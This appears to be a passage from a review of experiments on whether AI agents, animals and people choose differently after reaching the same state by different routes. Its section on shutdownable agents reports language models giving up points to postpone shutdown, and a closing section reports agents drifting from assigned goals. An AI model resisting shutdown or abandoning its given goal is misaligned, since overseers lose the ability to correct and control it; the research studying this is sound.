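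Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid, where it had to pick up a key and pass through a locked door. At each step the model saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but none of its past positions or moves. The researchers estimated its beliefs with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information off a model's internal activations, and inferred the value it placed on each position from its moves. They defined the *belief–action gap* for a chosen action a as

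gap = max over a′ of E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

where g(a) is the inferred value of the position to which a leads, and E averages over the model's estimated beliefs. A gap of zero means that no other action looked better given those beliefs.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards. The probes located the model's position less accurately after reasoning than before, so its beliefs had not become sharper. The researchers also asked the model about the grid at various points in its reasoning. Its preferred move changed on 682 occasions, and the accuracy of its answers about the present state changed on only 14 of them. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

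The model's preferred move could therefore change while its reported beliefs stayed the same, even though it had no record of earlier moves to care about. But the estimates are rough. The inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. A probe also can't show that the model uses the information it detects.

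Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found something similar with three models in another grid game and a simulated web shop. In 34% to 58% of situations in the grid game, depending on the model, a probe could identify the best move from the model's activations but the model preferred a worse one. The models also often went back and forth between the same actions, the weakest in 81% of its games. The researchers attribute this to the models' failure to use what their activations already contained, although an agent that enjoys the trip might behave the same way. When they adjusted the activations to favour the better move, the weakest model's rate of looping fell from 85% to 64% on a set of 100 test maps.

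All of these models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may make fewer such mistakes. An experimenter still has to show that an agent can act on what it knows before treating a puzzling choice as evidence of a preference. One way to do this is to include some choices with an obvious right answer and see how often the agent gets them wrong.

### Does an unstated choice exist?

Some tests require an agent to make a choice or plan without revealing it. A person can do this, but a language model may have nothing to remember.

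Shkolnikov showed two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which they had chosen, their answers were spread over the ten options. The text before that question was the same in every run, so each model was in the same internal state when he asked it. The differences can only have arisen when the model answered.

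He compared this with a version in which the context stated that the secret choice was number 8. Both models then kept to that choice, giving it about 99.9% of the probability and, when asked for the item itself, recovering it in all 160 cases.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) describes a similar case. GPT-5.1 offered to host the game, claimed to be thinking of a five-letter word and said it contained no A. When the player asked for an honest answer, the model said it had not chosen a word. This admission is no better evidence than the original claim, since the model also produced it after the fact, but it fits Shkolnikov's result.

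To find out whether a language model is resolute, an experimenter should have it write its plan into the context. If the plan was only in the model's reasoning, it may be gone by the next turn, because the standard chat format for both of Mouseli and Moayedi's models deletes earlier reasoning. For the same reason, a model asked why it chose differently after two routes may make up an explanation on the spot.

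### Hungry starlings

The route a person or animal took can also affect their body. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, showed how easily an experimenter can overlook this.

Several researchers reported that animals change their preference between two options when a worse third option, a *decoy*, is available. They took this as irrational, because a worse option shouldn't affect how the other two compare. But animals have to learn what each option offers by trying it many times, and trying different decoys can give them different amounts of food.

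The researchers trained European starlings to peck coloured keys for food. The two main options gave five units of food after 10 seconds or two units after 4 seconds. One decoy gave five units after 20 seconds and the other gave one unit after 4 seconds. Both decoys gave the same amount of food per second of waiting, but a 60-second pause followed every trial, so birds trained with the five-unit decoy ate more over a whole session. In a route test, the two kinds of training would be the routes, and the choice between the two main options would be the state that both lead to.

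The researchers ran three versions of the experiment, and each bird went through both the high-food and the low-food treatment.

| Version | Birds | Did preference between the main options differ between treatments? |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, but extra food to mimic what each decoy would have supplied | 10 | Yes: birds on less food preferred the larger, later reward more strongly (p < 0.01) |
| Decoys, with food intake left to differ | 6 | Probably, in the same direction (p = 0.06) |
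| Decoys, with extra food to make intake equal | 6 | No detectable difference (p = 0.68) |

Changing food intake alone was enough to change the birds' preference, and the decoys had no detectable effect once the birds had eaten the same amount. In the group whose intake differed, the preference for the larger reward also grew faster during a session when the birds were getting less food, as expected if they were getting hungrier. A bird's choice depended on its route when its state was defined as only the keys in front of it, but including how well fed it was apparently removed that dependence.

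A test with only six birds could easily miss a modest effect of the decoys. The researchers didn't directly test whether the effect differed between the two groups with decoys, and p-values of 0.06 in one and 0.68 in the other don't show that it did. The version without decoys is the strongest evidence, because it reproduced the effect by changing only the birds' internal state. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every such finding in animals.

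Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that how much food an animal has already collected could explain some apparent effects of its past choices. In a study of grey jays, some birds first chose between one raisin and three, while others chose between two identical single raisins. All of them then chose between one raisin a short way into a tube and three raisins further in, where the danger presumably seemed greater. The birds that had been offered only single raisins chose the three more often. The original study attributed this to a bias in how the jays compared options. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that these birds had collected about 25 raisins by then, compared with 62 for the others, so they had more to gain from taking a risk.

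Feeding all the animals just before the test may not be enough to remove such differences, because animals often learn faster about rewards when they need them more. A bird that was hungry during training may therefore estimate each key's worth differently. In the version with equal intake, the researchers addressed this by topping up the birds' food twice in every block of training trials.

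## How can exploration, habit and chance be ruled out?

The starlings could learn what each key gave only by pecking it. An agent that has to learn this way may give something up to leave an item and again to come back to it, even if it doesn't value the round trip itself.

### Paying to find out

Suppose an agent that wants only coins holds A, which earns 4 coins a round. The experimenter offers B, which has a 0.3 probability of earning 10 coins in every round and otherwise never earns anything. Holding B for one round shows which is the case. Each swap costs one coin, and five rounds remain.

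If the agent stays with A, it earns 5 × 4 = 20 coins. If it tries B and B is good, it keeps B and ends with 50 − 1 = 49. If B is worthless, the agent earns nothing for a round, pays another coin to return, and holds A for the last four rounds, which leaves it with 16 − 2 = 14. On average, trying B is worth

0.3 × 49 + 0.7 × 14 = 24.5

so the agent should try it. But 70% of the time it will end up back at A, two fees poorer, just as if someone had money-pumped it. The proof that an agent with fixed values never completes a costly cycle assumed that the agent understands the offers, and this one doesn't yet know what B is worth.

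The agent should try B only if at least three rounds remain. With one round left, trying B is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 coins and staying is worth 4. With n rounds left, where n is at least 2, trying B is worth 5.8n − 4.5 coins and staying is worth 4n.

This agent also fails a route test if the state includes only the item, the coins and the rounds left. With three rounds left, it will pay to swap A for B if it has never tried B, but will keep A if it has found B worthless. If the state also includes the agent's belief about B, its choices again depend only on its state.

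### Four controls

The most direct control is to reveal the payoffs. An agent that knows what B earns either swaps once and stays at B or never swaps. The experimenter can also offer to sell the information. An agent that knows B's value before swapping expects to earn 0.3 × 49 + 0.7 × 20 = 28.7 coins, so the explorer would pay up to 4.2 coins to be told. An agent that just enjoys swapping has much less reason to buy the information.

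Testing on the last round removes the reason to explore, since the agent can't use what it learns. Running many laps also helps, because an explorer has nothing left to discover after trying each item. The extra laps help only if the payoffs stay the same and the agent knows it. If the payoffs drift, an explorer has good reason to keep checking them.

Finally, the experimenter can offer the trades around the circle in the reverse direction, which an agent with cyclic preferences will refuse. The table gives the predictions for a three-item circle with small fees.

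| Explanation | Payoffs revealed | Last round | Many laps | Reversed circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Stops | Stops | Stops once it has tried everything | May go round once, if it still has something to learn |
| Cyclic preference | Continues | Accepts the next swap | Continues | Refuses |
| Noise | Accepts as often as before | Accepts as often as before | Accepts as often as before | Accepts as often as before |
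| Habit of accepting | Continues | Accepts | Continues | Accepts |

The prediction for noise on the last round is too simple for people, because their choices get noisier when there is more to learn. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from 1,392 people who had played the Horizon Task, a game with two slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, and the player then has either one free choice or six. Players have the same information at the first free choice in both versions, so any difference in that choice must come from the number of choices left.

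People were more likely to pick the machine they had seen less of when they had six choices to make than when they had one, and their choices depended less on which machine had paid more so far. A standard statistical model predicted 80.7% of first choices in the one-choice games and 73.2% in the six-choice games. People became more predictable over the six choices, but even their last choice was harder to predict than the single choice in a one-choice game.

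An experimenter who wants to remove exploration should therefore use a fresh one-round game instead of the last round of a long one. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, which used the same task, gives another reason to do this, because the one-round game provides a baseline for how much each person likes or dislikes unknown odds and how much their choices vary even when exploring has no benefit.

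Language models tend to explore too little. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave them two choices, one between options that each paid off 25% of the time and one between options that paid off 75% and 25% of the time. The models rarely checked the alternative in either case. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models often settled early on a worse option unless the instructions told them to explore. A model that refuses to leave A may therefore have failed to see the value of trying B, so its refusal is poor evidence of fixed values.

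Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that informative labels made language models explore less. This helped the models when the labels matched the payoffs and hurt them badly when they didn't. The experimenter should therefore give items neutral labels and reassign those labels between runs.

### Repeating the last action

An agent may also accept a swap just because it accepted the previous one. The clearest examples come from *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to predict what an expert would do next. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for twenty steps and then drives for twenty. A program that always repeats the previous action predicts every step after the first correctly, except the one when the light changes. If the program drives a car itself, it may wait at the light forever.

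*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and suggests that it arises when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can easily work out past actions from what it observes. Leaving past actions out of the input isn't enough, according to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), because learners commonly recover them from earlier observations. For example, two successive camera images show whether the car was moving. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) notes that programs that see a history of observations sometimes do worse than programs that see only the latest one.

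A copycat's choices depend on its history, but it has no preference about the past. In the swap game, one kind of copycat repeats "swap" whatever it holds, so it will accept every offer in a costly cycle. It will also pass a route test that compares A–B–A with A–C–A, because its last action on both routes was a swap. To detect this copying, the experimenter needs a third route on which the agent's last action was to keep its item, with the same number of coins and steps as the other two.

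An agent that copies the pattern in its record will fail the original route test, because it continues A–B–A with B and A–C–A with C. The collector does the opposite, because it wants the item it hasn't held yet. The direction of the difference helps to tell them apart, but an agent that had come to prefer the item it had tried would behave like the pattern copier.

The experimenter can weaken a habit by putting several unrelated choices between the route and the test. Moving the options also helps, because an agent that repeats a button press will then choose a different item. The experimenter can also announce that an item has become worthless. An agent that keeps paying for it is probably acting out of habit, or hasn't understood the announcement.

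Successfully predicting an agent's next choice from its past choices doesn't reveal whether the agent was repeating itself or learning. An agent that has found a good item keeps choosing it, which looks like habit. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) points out that predicting an agent will repeat its last choice can therefore work well on data from reward learning. The researchers trained neural networks to predict simulated agents' next choices from their earlier choices, without the rewards. The networks beat random guessing even when the agents had no built-in tendency to repeat themselves. The networks also beat four simple rules, including one based on how often agents stayed with their last choice.

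### How often chance completes the circle

An agent that accepts each offer with probability one half, whatever it holds, will complete a three-swap circle with probability 0.5³ = 12.5%. In 40 runs, the experimenter should expect about five completed circles from an agent with no preferences.

The next table adds an agent that accepts almost anything and one that has cyclic preferences but makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

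| Agent | Completes one lap | Completes two laps | Completes one lap in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any offer half the time | 12.5% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Accepts any offer 90% of the time | 73% | 53% | 73% |
| Has cyclic preferences and errs 10% of the time | 73% | 53% | 0.1% |

Extra laps rule out the first agent but can't separate the other two. Only the reversed circle does that.

Chance also affects route tests. Suppose agents accept a swap 50% of the time after one route and 65% of the time after another. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance). The number of runs needed on each route is approximately

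n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. This gives 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 166, and a slightly more exact formula gives 170. Detecting a difference of 5 points instead of 15 would take more than 1,500 runs on each route. An experimenter who compares twenty pairs of routes should also expect about one false alarm, unless the threshold for significance is stricter.

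These figures assume that the runs are independent. Asking a language model the same question 170 times measures how much its answers to that wording vary. A different wording could produce a different rate, so the runs should cover several wordings.

A further check is whether the variation is really chance. In the Horizon Task data, Luo and colleagues tested whether the extra noise in longer games was a pattern that the standard model was too simple to capture. Seven kinds of neural network left almost the same gap in accuracy as the standard model, predicting 81.1% of choices in short games and 73.1% in long ones. Networks that carried information over from earlier games still left a gap of 5.4 points. Other history effects could still exist, but those the networks captured were too small to explain the noise.

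Language models can have the opposite problem of too little randomness. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) found that some models behave almost deterministically even at a *temperature* of 1, a setting that lets chance affect each word. They told a model how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number in 100. They then simulated ten new flips using its estimate, told it the result, and repeated the process.

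A model that scales up the last result will eventually reach all heads or all tails and stay there. If it starts with three heads out of ten, it ends at all heads 30% of the time. GPT-4o mini followed this pattern, so where its runs ended depended on where they began. But the scaling rule is state-based, because it uses only the latest count. Differences in where runs end therefore don't show that the agent used its history, so a route test has to compare choices made in the same state.

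### Cyclic choices without cyclic preferences

When choices are noisy, it isn't obvious what counts as a cyclic preference. *Transitivity* requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also to prefer A to C, but a noisy agent may choose A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) uses two versions of transitivity that apply to probabilities. P(A, B) is the probability that the agent chooses A over B.

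*Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least one half, then P(A, C) is too. The *mixture model* instead assumes that the agent has a transitive ranking every time it chooses, but that the ranking varies at random. With up to five options, and given that one of the two offered is always chosen, this is equivalent to

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

for every three options.

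An agent can satisfy either condition without satisfying the other. If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are 0.9 and P(A, C) is 0.6, weak stochastic transitivity holds, but the mixture model fails because P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) is 1.2, which is more than 1. Under the mixture model, an agent that ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time must have both rankings at once at least 80% of the time, so it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

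An agent can complete a money pump by chance even if each of its rankings is transitive. Suppose its ranking, from best to worst, is equally likely to be A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. If it draws a new ranking before each offer and the fees are negligible, it accepts all three trades around the cycle with probability (2/3)³, about 30%, in one direction and (1/3)³, about 4%, in the other.

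The reversed-circle test would not distinguish this agent from one with noisy cyclic preferences. But if the agent kept the same ranking for as long as a lap takes, it would never complete one in either direction. Asking for all three choices at once would show whether its preferences are ever cyclic at a single moment.

### What it takes to find no difference

To support the claim that an agent is state-based, an experimenter needs an *equivalence test*, which starts by specifying the largest difference between two routes that would be too small to matter. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the routes have the same effect. With ten runs on each route, the experimenter would miss most real differences.

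With a margin of 10 percentage points, the experimenter concludes that the routes are equivalent only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance rates lies entirely between −10 and +10. Even if the true acceptance rate is 50% on both routes, the experimenter needs about 430 runs on each route for an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion.

The bygones experiment by Cubitt and colleagues would pass an equivalence test only if the margin were wider than about 21 points. The 90% interval for the effect of having survived a risk runs from about 21 points less gambling to 8 points more.

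Song and colleagues use Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They count a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity and one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. They treat anything in between as inconclusive, so an experimenter doesn't mistake a lack of data for evidence either way.

### Agents trained to choose at random

Some agents are meant to make certain choices at random. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) aim to train AI systems that don't resist being shut down. They propose giving an agent preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, so that it has preferential gaps between being shut down sooner and later. They define lacking a preference by behaviour, as choosing between two options at random.

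They trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid with a button that delays shutdown. Each agent plays the same game many times in a row. In game i, its reward under *DReST* (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where c is the value of the coins it collects and m is the most it could have collected in a game of that length. N is the number of times it has already chosen that length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Each repetition of a length therefore reduces the reward for choosing it again.

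Suppose there are two games and two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects all the coins it can. The first game earns 1. The second earns 0.95 if the agent repeats its first length and 1.05 if it doesn't. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.95 in total, and one that tosses a fair coin earns 2.00 on average. An agent that alternated would earn 2.05, but it would need to know which game it was in. The researchers make the games indistinguishable to the agent, so its policy can't depend on its earlier choices even though its reward does, and the best it can do is choose at random.

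After training, these agents pressed the button about half the time, while agents trained on an ordinary reward almost always pressed it. The researchers measured this with *neutrality*, which is 1 if the agent chooses two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The DReST agents scored 0.99 and the others 0.20. Whichever length a DReST agent chose, it reliably collected the best coin it could reach in that time. This is the best evidence that the randomness was learned, since a merely error-prone agent would also make mistakes about the coins.

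However, the behavioural definition can't distinguish a lack of preference from a preference with occasional mistakes. An agent that chooses the longer game 95% of the time lacks a preference by this definition, but it may prefer the longer game and occasionally make a mistake. Its neutrality would be 0.29 in either case.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method from agents with a simple lookup table as their policy to neural networks, including a language model that scored 0.96 on neutrality. An October 2026 update to the paper reported that the order of the options partly explained some of the earlier language-model results. A model that always picks the first option looks perfectly random if the experimenter pools answers from both orders. The researchers therefore retrained four models with the options in random order, then compared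 answers from a single order with answers split between the two orders. Almost all of the randomness remained within a single order.

The new models scored between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training. The scores are slightly too low because the researchers estimated them from eight answers to each question. Even a fair coin would average only about 0.90, since eight tosses often don't split evenly.

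They also tested whether the models would give up points to postpone shutdown. In one example, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, which gives its work a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, which gives it a score of 9. It can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75% by taking an action that lowers its score by two points whenever shutdown comes. This raises its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a model with no preference about when it is shut down should refuse. Qwen3-14B took such actions 87% of the time after ordinary training and 68% after DReST. The other three models' rates fell by 5 to 20 percentage points, and all four models still took such actions in most cases.

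Added noise could explain part of this drop, but not all of it. Noise pulls any rate towards 50%, yet Qwen3-14B's rate fell from 71% to 45% when the gain from acting was small. Noise would also have made the models act less often when acting improved their score at one or both shutdown times and lowered it at neither, but they still acted 95% to 100% of the time in those cases. Raising an untrained model's temperature didn't reproduce the effect, although no temperature made it as random as DReST did.

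*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that an agent trained to choose at random gives up coins whenever a longer game would earn more, and that this loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they measure usefulness relative to the length the agent chose, not by the total number of coins it collects. They argue that rewarding the total would teach the agent to prefer longer games, the preference they want to avoid.

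## What happens when trained AI agents reach the same state by different routes?

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning can't fail a route test, because their policy takes only the present state as input. They can still do badly in a state that another agent handles well, which is easy to mistake for an effect of the past. Language models differ because they read a record of what came before, and several studies have changed that record to see how the models respond.

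### Taking over from a stranger

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents to keep simulated robots moving without falling over. They trained ten agents for each combination of four robots (a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant) and four training methods. In their *relay evaluation*, one agent controls the robot for a while, then a separately trained agent takes over. They counted a failure if the robot fell within 500 steps of the handover.

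To make sure a good agent could carry on from each handover, they recorded 200 runs per agent, kept the 100 with the highest reward and took five states from each of those runs. The table gives the results for two common training methods, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In each row, both agents learned by the same method.

| Robot | Method | Failures when agents continue their own runs | Failures when agents take over from a stranger |
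|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | SAC | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Humanoid | PPO | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker | SAC | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Walker | PPO | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | SAC | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Hopper | PPO | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant | SAC | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Ant | PPO | 1.0% | 3.5% |

These are averages over agents that differed a great deal. For SAC on the humanoid, the standard deviation was 34 points.

The simulator starts the second agent in exactly the state that the first one left. The experiment doesn't compare one agent's choices in the same state after two different histories, and that comparison would be pointless here because each policy has no memory and chooses actions from the present state alone. If a PPO agent had steered the humanoid into another agent's posture by itself, it would have acted the same way from there and fallen just as often.

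The past matters here only through training, which determined the states each agent had practised in. Lan and colleagues plotted the states that six humanoid agents passed through and found almost no overlap, even between agents trained by the same method. Each agent balanced the robot by holding its upper body in a particular posture, so an agent that took over from another had to correct a posture it had never encountered. SAC agents learn to estimate how much reward they will collect from a given state. On the humanoid, this estimate averaged 590 in an agent's own states. In other SAC agents' states, it averaged 305 where the agent went on to succeed and 103 where it fell.

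The researchers' training fix, *Self-Trajectory Augmentation*, uses these estimates to choose where some practice runs begin. Instead of the usual starting position, the agent starts these runs from a state it visited earlier in training. The program picks five such states at random, leaving out any that didn't lead to good rewards over the next 50 steps, and uses the one with the lowest estimate. This gives the agent more practice from states where its confidence is low.

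With this fix, the failure rate of SAC agents taking over from other SAC agents fell from 38.0% to 5.8% on the humanoid, from 26.9% to 7.3% on the walker and from 32.6% to 9.8% on the hopper. The agents did as well as before on ordinary runs and needed no extra practice. Starting practice runs from states reached by 16 other trained agents also helped but took far more computing, and using only one other agent raised the humanoid failure rate to 55.7%.

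The fix changed only where practice began, not the task or its rewards. If the agents had failed because they valued their own way of reaching a state, more varied practice would not obviously have helped. Poor generalisation explains both the failures and the improvement. The retrained agents still moved the robot into their own posture after each handover, but could now do so without falling.

### A model that can see its first answer

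When a language model takes over from a given state, the experimenter also has to decide what it will read about how that state came about. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) varied this directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, which of two latitudes belonged to a named city, then asked again with advice supposedly from another model whose stated accuracy was between 50% and 100%. The other model was fictional, so the researchers could make its advice agree with the first answer or oppose it. In a third version, they withheld the advice.

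The model could see its first answer in half of the second questions, and the researchers replaced that answer with "xx" in the other half. The city, the two latitudes and the advice were the same in both halves, so this is a proper route test if the state is defined as those three things. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first.

| Version | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
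|---|---|---|
| No advice | About 12% | 0% |
| Advice agreed with the first answer | Close to 0% | 0% |
| Advice opposed the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average of the three versions | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Made-up cities, with their latitudes listed in the prompt (average) | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer credited to another model (average) | 31.3% | 33.2% |

(The figure of 12% follows from the average, since almost no answers changed when the advice agreed.)

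When a model can't see its first answer, its second is a fresh random sample, so the two can differ without the model having changed its mind. If it gives one latitude a 94% probability, two independent answers will differ about 11% of the time. We still need to explain why the rate falls to zero when the model can see its first answer.

The other models showed the same effect to different degrees. When the advice opposed the first answer, Gemma 3 27B changed its answer 73.8% of the time with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it shown. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the rates were 81.8% and 36.2%. GPT-4o's rates hardly differed with opposing advice (87.9% and 83.8%), but without advice it changed 35.2% of hidden answers and only 0.7% of visible ones.

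Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the effect, one of which was that the model simply copies the letter it sees. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it almost always gets right, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model then changed its answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its own answer in place. So it must have reconsidered the question, although it may have copied the answer in some of the cases where it kept the wrong one.

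The effect was about as large with made-up cities, where the prompt contained everything the model needed to answer. This rules out another possible main cause, that the model gives more weight to the prompt than to what it learned in training.

Finally, they credited the first answer to another model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. This is the replaced record described earlier. The result is the most informative in the paper because a model that just repeated a visible letter would do so no matter who was said to have written it.

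Perhaps the model becomes more confident because it treats its own earlier answer as evidence, but that would be a poor reason. Suppose the model gives one latitude a 75% chance of being right and picks it. The model gets no information about the city from its pick that it couldn't work out again from the question, so its confidence should stay at 75%. Another model's answer could contain new information, yet it had no effect. However, the prompt said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to discount its answer, so the two versions differed in more than whose answer was shown.

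Seeing the first answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers calculated this confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, so the rise is a finer measure of the same tendency to repeat the answer, not separate evidence of a changed belief.

They suggest that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself, much as people rate an option more highly after choosing it. But a habit learned in training would produce the same choices. Of the results in this section, this one comes closest to a preference about the past, but it concerns a quiz answer, and the model gives up nothing to be consistent.

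However, the models often gave the latest message more weight than the record. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, while agreeing advice moved it 1.1 times as far. Even when the prompt put the adviser's accuracy at 50%, no better than a coin toss, the model usually switched unless its confidence in its first answer was above 0.77. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made the models too deferential.

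### When a model reads its own output and reverses

A model shown its earlier answer doesn't always stick to it. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) gave models from four companies Korean-language decision problems about students, some involving ethical conflicts or scarce resources. They put each model's earlier output back into its context and recorded how often it reversed its decision. This *decision flip rate* ranged from 0.01 to 0.85 across models.

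The problem stayed the same, so the state matched. But models also answer the same problem differently in separate runs, so a flip rate alone can't show that the earlier output had any effect. The largest rate, 0.85, allows a rough check. If the problems had two options, two independent answers from the same model would differ at most half the time, so a rate this high would mean that reading the earlier output pushed the model away from its first decision.

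Lee and Park think models confuse different kinds of information in their context, for example by treating an earlier guess as an established fact. They therefore required the model to sort the information into facts, assumptions and emotional signals before deciding, and to carry this list forward. Among the newer models, the flip rate fell from 0.385 to 0.069. When they gave a model a fixed list to start from, its decisions hardly varied, which suggests that most of the instability arose while the model was interpreting the situation.

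That account involves mistaken beliefs and doesn't require a preference about the past. Lee and Park also stress that they measured only consistency, so the more consistent decisions may not have been better.

### Reversing the order of two phases

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, varied a longer stretch of history. In the newsvendor problem, a seller has to order stock before knowing the demand, and anything left over is worthless. The researchers set the price at 12 francs a unit and the cost at either 3 francs (high margin) or 9 francs (low margin). In the basic version, demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The best order q is the one for which

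P(demand ≤ q) = (price − cost) / price

This gives 0.75 and an order of 225 when the margin is high, and 0.25 and an order of 75 when it is low.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small model LLaMA-8B played a 15-round version with feedback after each round. Some runs began with the high-margin phase and others with the low-margin phase. The best order quantity depends only on the price, the cost and the range of demand, all of which the model knows. Earlier sales and profits don't affect it, so the state is easy to match.

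Liu and colleagues report how far each model's orders moved from the average demand towards the best order, as a fraction of the whole distance. (The paper's formula inverts this fraction, but the reported scores fit only the version described here.) Converting the scores back into units gives the approximate average orders below.

| Model | High margin, played first | High margin, played second | Low margin, played first | Low margin, played second |
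|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 181 | 184 | 172 | 179 |
| GPT-4o | 180 | 172 | 158 | 179 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 150 | 160 | 157 |
| Best order | 225 | 225 | 75 | 75 |

Only GPT-4o's orders consistently depended on which phase came first. It ordered 8 units fewer in the high-margin phase if it had already played the low-margin one, and 21 units more in the low-margin phase if it had already played the high-margin one. In both cases, its orders seem to have shifted towards the level it was used to from the earlier phase. GPT-4's orders shifted that way in one phase and slightly the opposite way in the other, and LLaMA-8B's shifted slightly the opposite way in both. With ten repetitions per condition, gaps of 2 or 3 units could easily be chance. Even the 21-unit gap is small compared with the models' errors, since all three ordered about twice as much as they should have when the margin was low.

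The researchers' main evidence for an order effect is how the models adjusted their order quantities between rounds. When GPT-4 started with the high-margin phase, it moved its order towards the latest demand 77.5% of the time in the first four rounds, and 80.0% of the time just after the margin changed. They take this persistence as a sign that the first phase set the pattern for the second. But an agent that always chases the latest demand, whatever the margin, would produce the same figures without remembering the first phase.

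Different demand draws could also explain part of the difference. Unless the researchers used the same draws for both sequences, a model that chases demand will order different quantities just because it saw different sales.

Another experiment in the paper gives a reason to doubt that GPT-4o valued sticking to its earlier orders. The researchers gave the models the formula for the best order and raised the range of demand to 901–1,200, so that no order in that range could lose money. GPT-4o's average orders were then within 0.11% of the best ones in both phases. An agent that wanted to keep its orders close to earlier ones would have had no reason to stop after seeing a formula. More likely, GPT-4o used its earlier orders as a guide when it didn't know what to order.

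### Inheriting a trading account

In the three studies of language models described so far, the model faced the same choice whatever its record contained. That isn't true of two studies of *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of the context, told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Stocks that served one goal were bad for the other. In one setting, the model had to pursue profits as an intermediate step, then recognise that this phase was over and return to cutting emissions. The researchers made sure that more than 95% of its portfolio was in profitable, high-emission stocks when the first phase ended.

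Two scores measure drift over the next ten steps. Drift through action is how much less of its budget the model invested in the right stocks than it did in a baseline run without a profit phase. If it invested 60% and the baseline was 80%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is how much more of the portfolio is still in the wrong stocks at the end than in the baseline run.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted. It never drifted through action in 240 runs, and it left only a few stocks unsold even after a profit phase of 64 steps, which filled more than 90,000 tokens (pieces of words). Claude 3.5 Haiku invested new money correctly, but the longer the first phase lasted, the less of its old portfolio it sold. GPT-4o also drifted substantially, and GPT-4o mini did so after only 16 steps.

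The baseline agent started with no stocks, whereas the agent returning from the profit phase had an account full of the wrong ones. Because their states differed, part of the score reflects the account the returning agent had to repair. A person who failed to sell might be showing the sunk-cost effect, or the endowment effect, in which people value things more because they own them. But the model may also have treated the instruction as applying only to new money, although the researchers had added a sentence telling it to sell.

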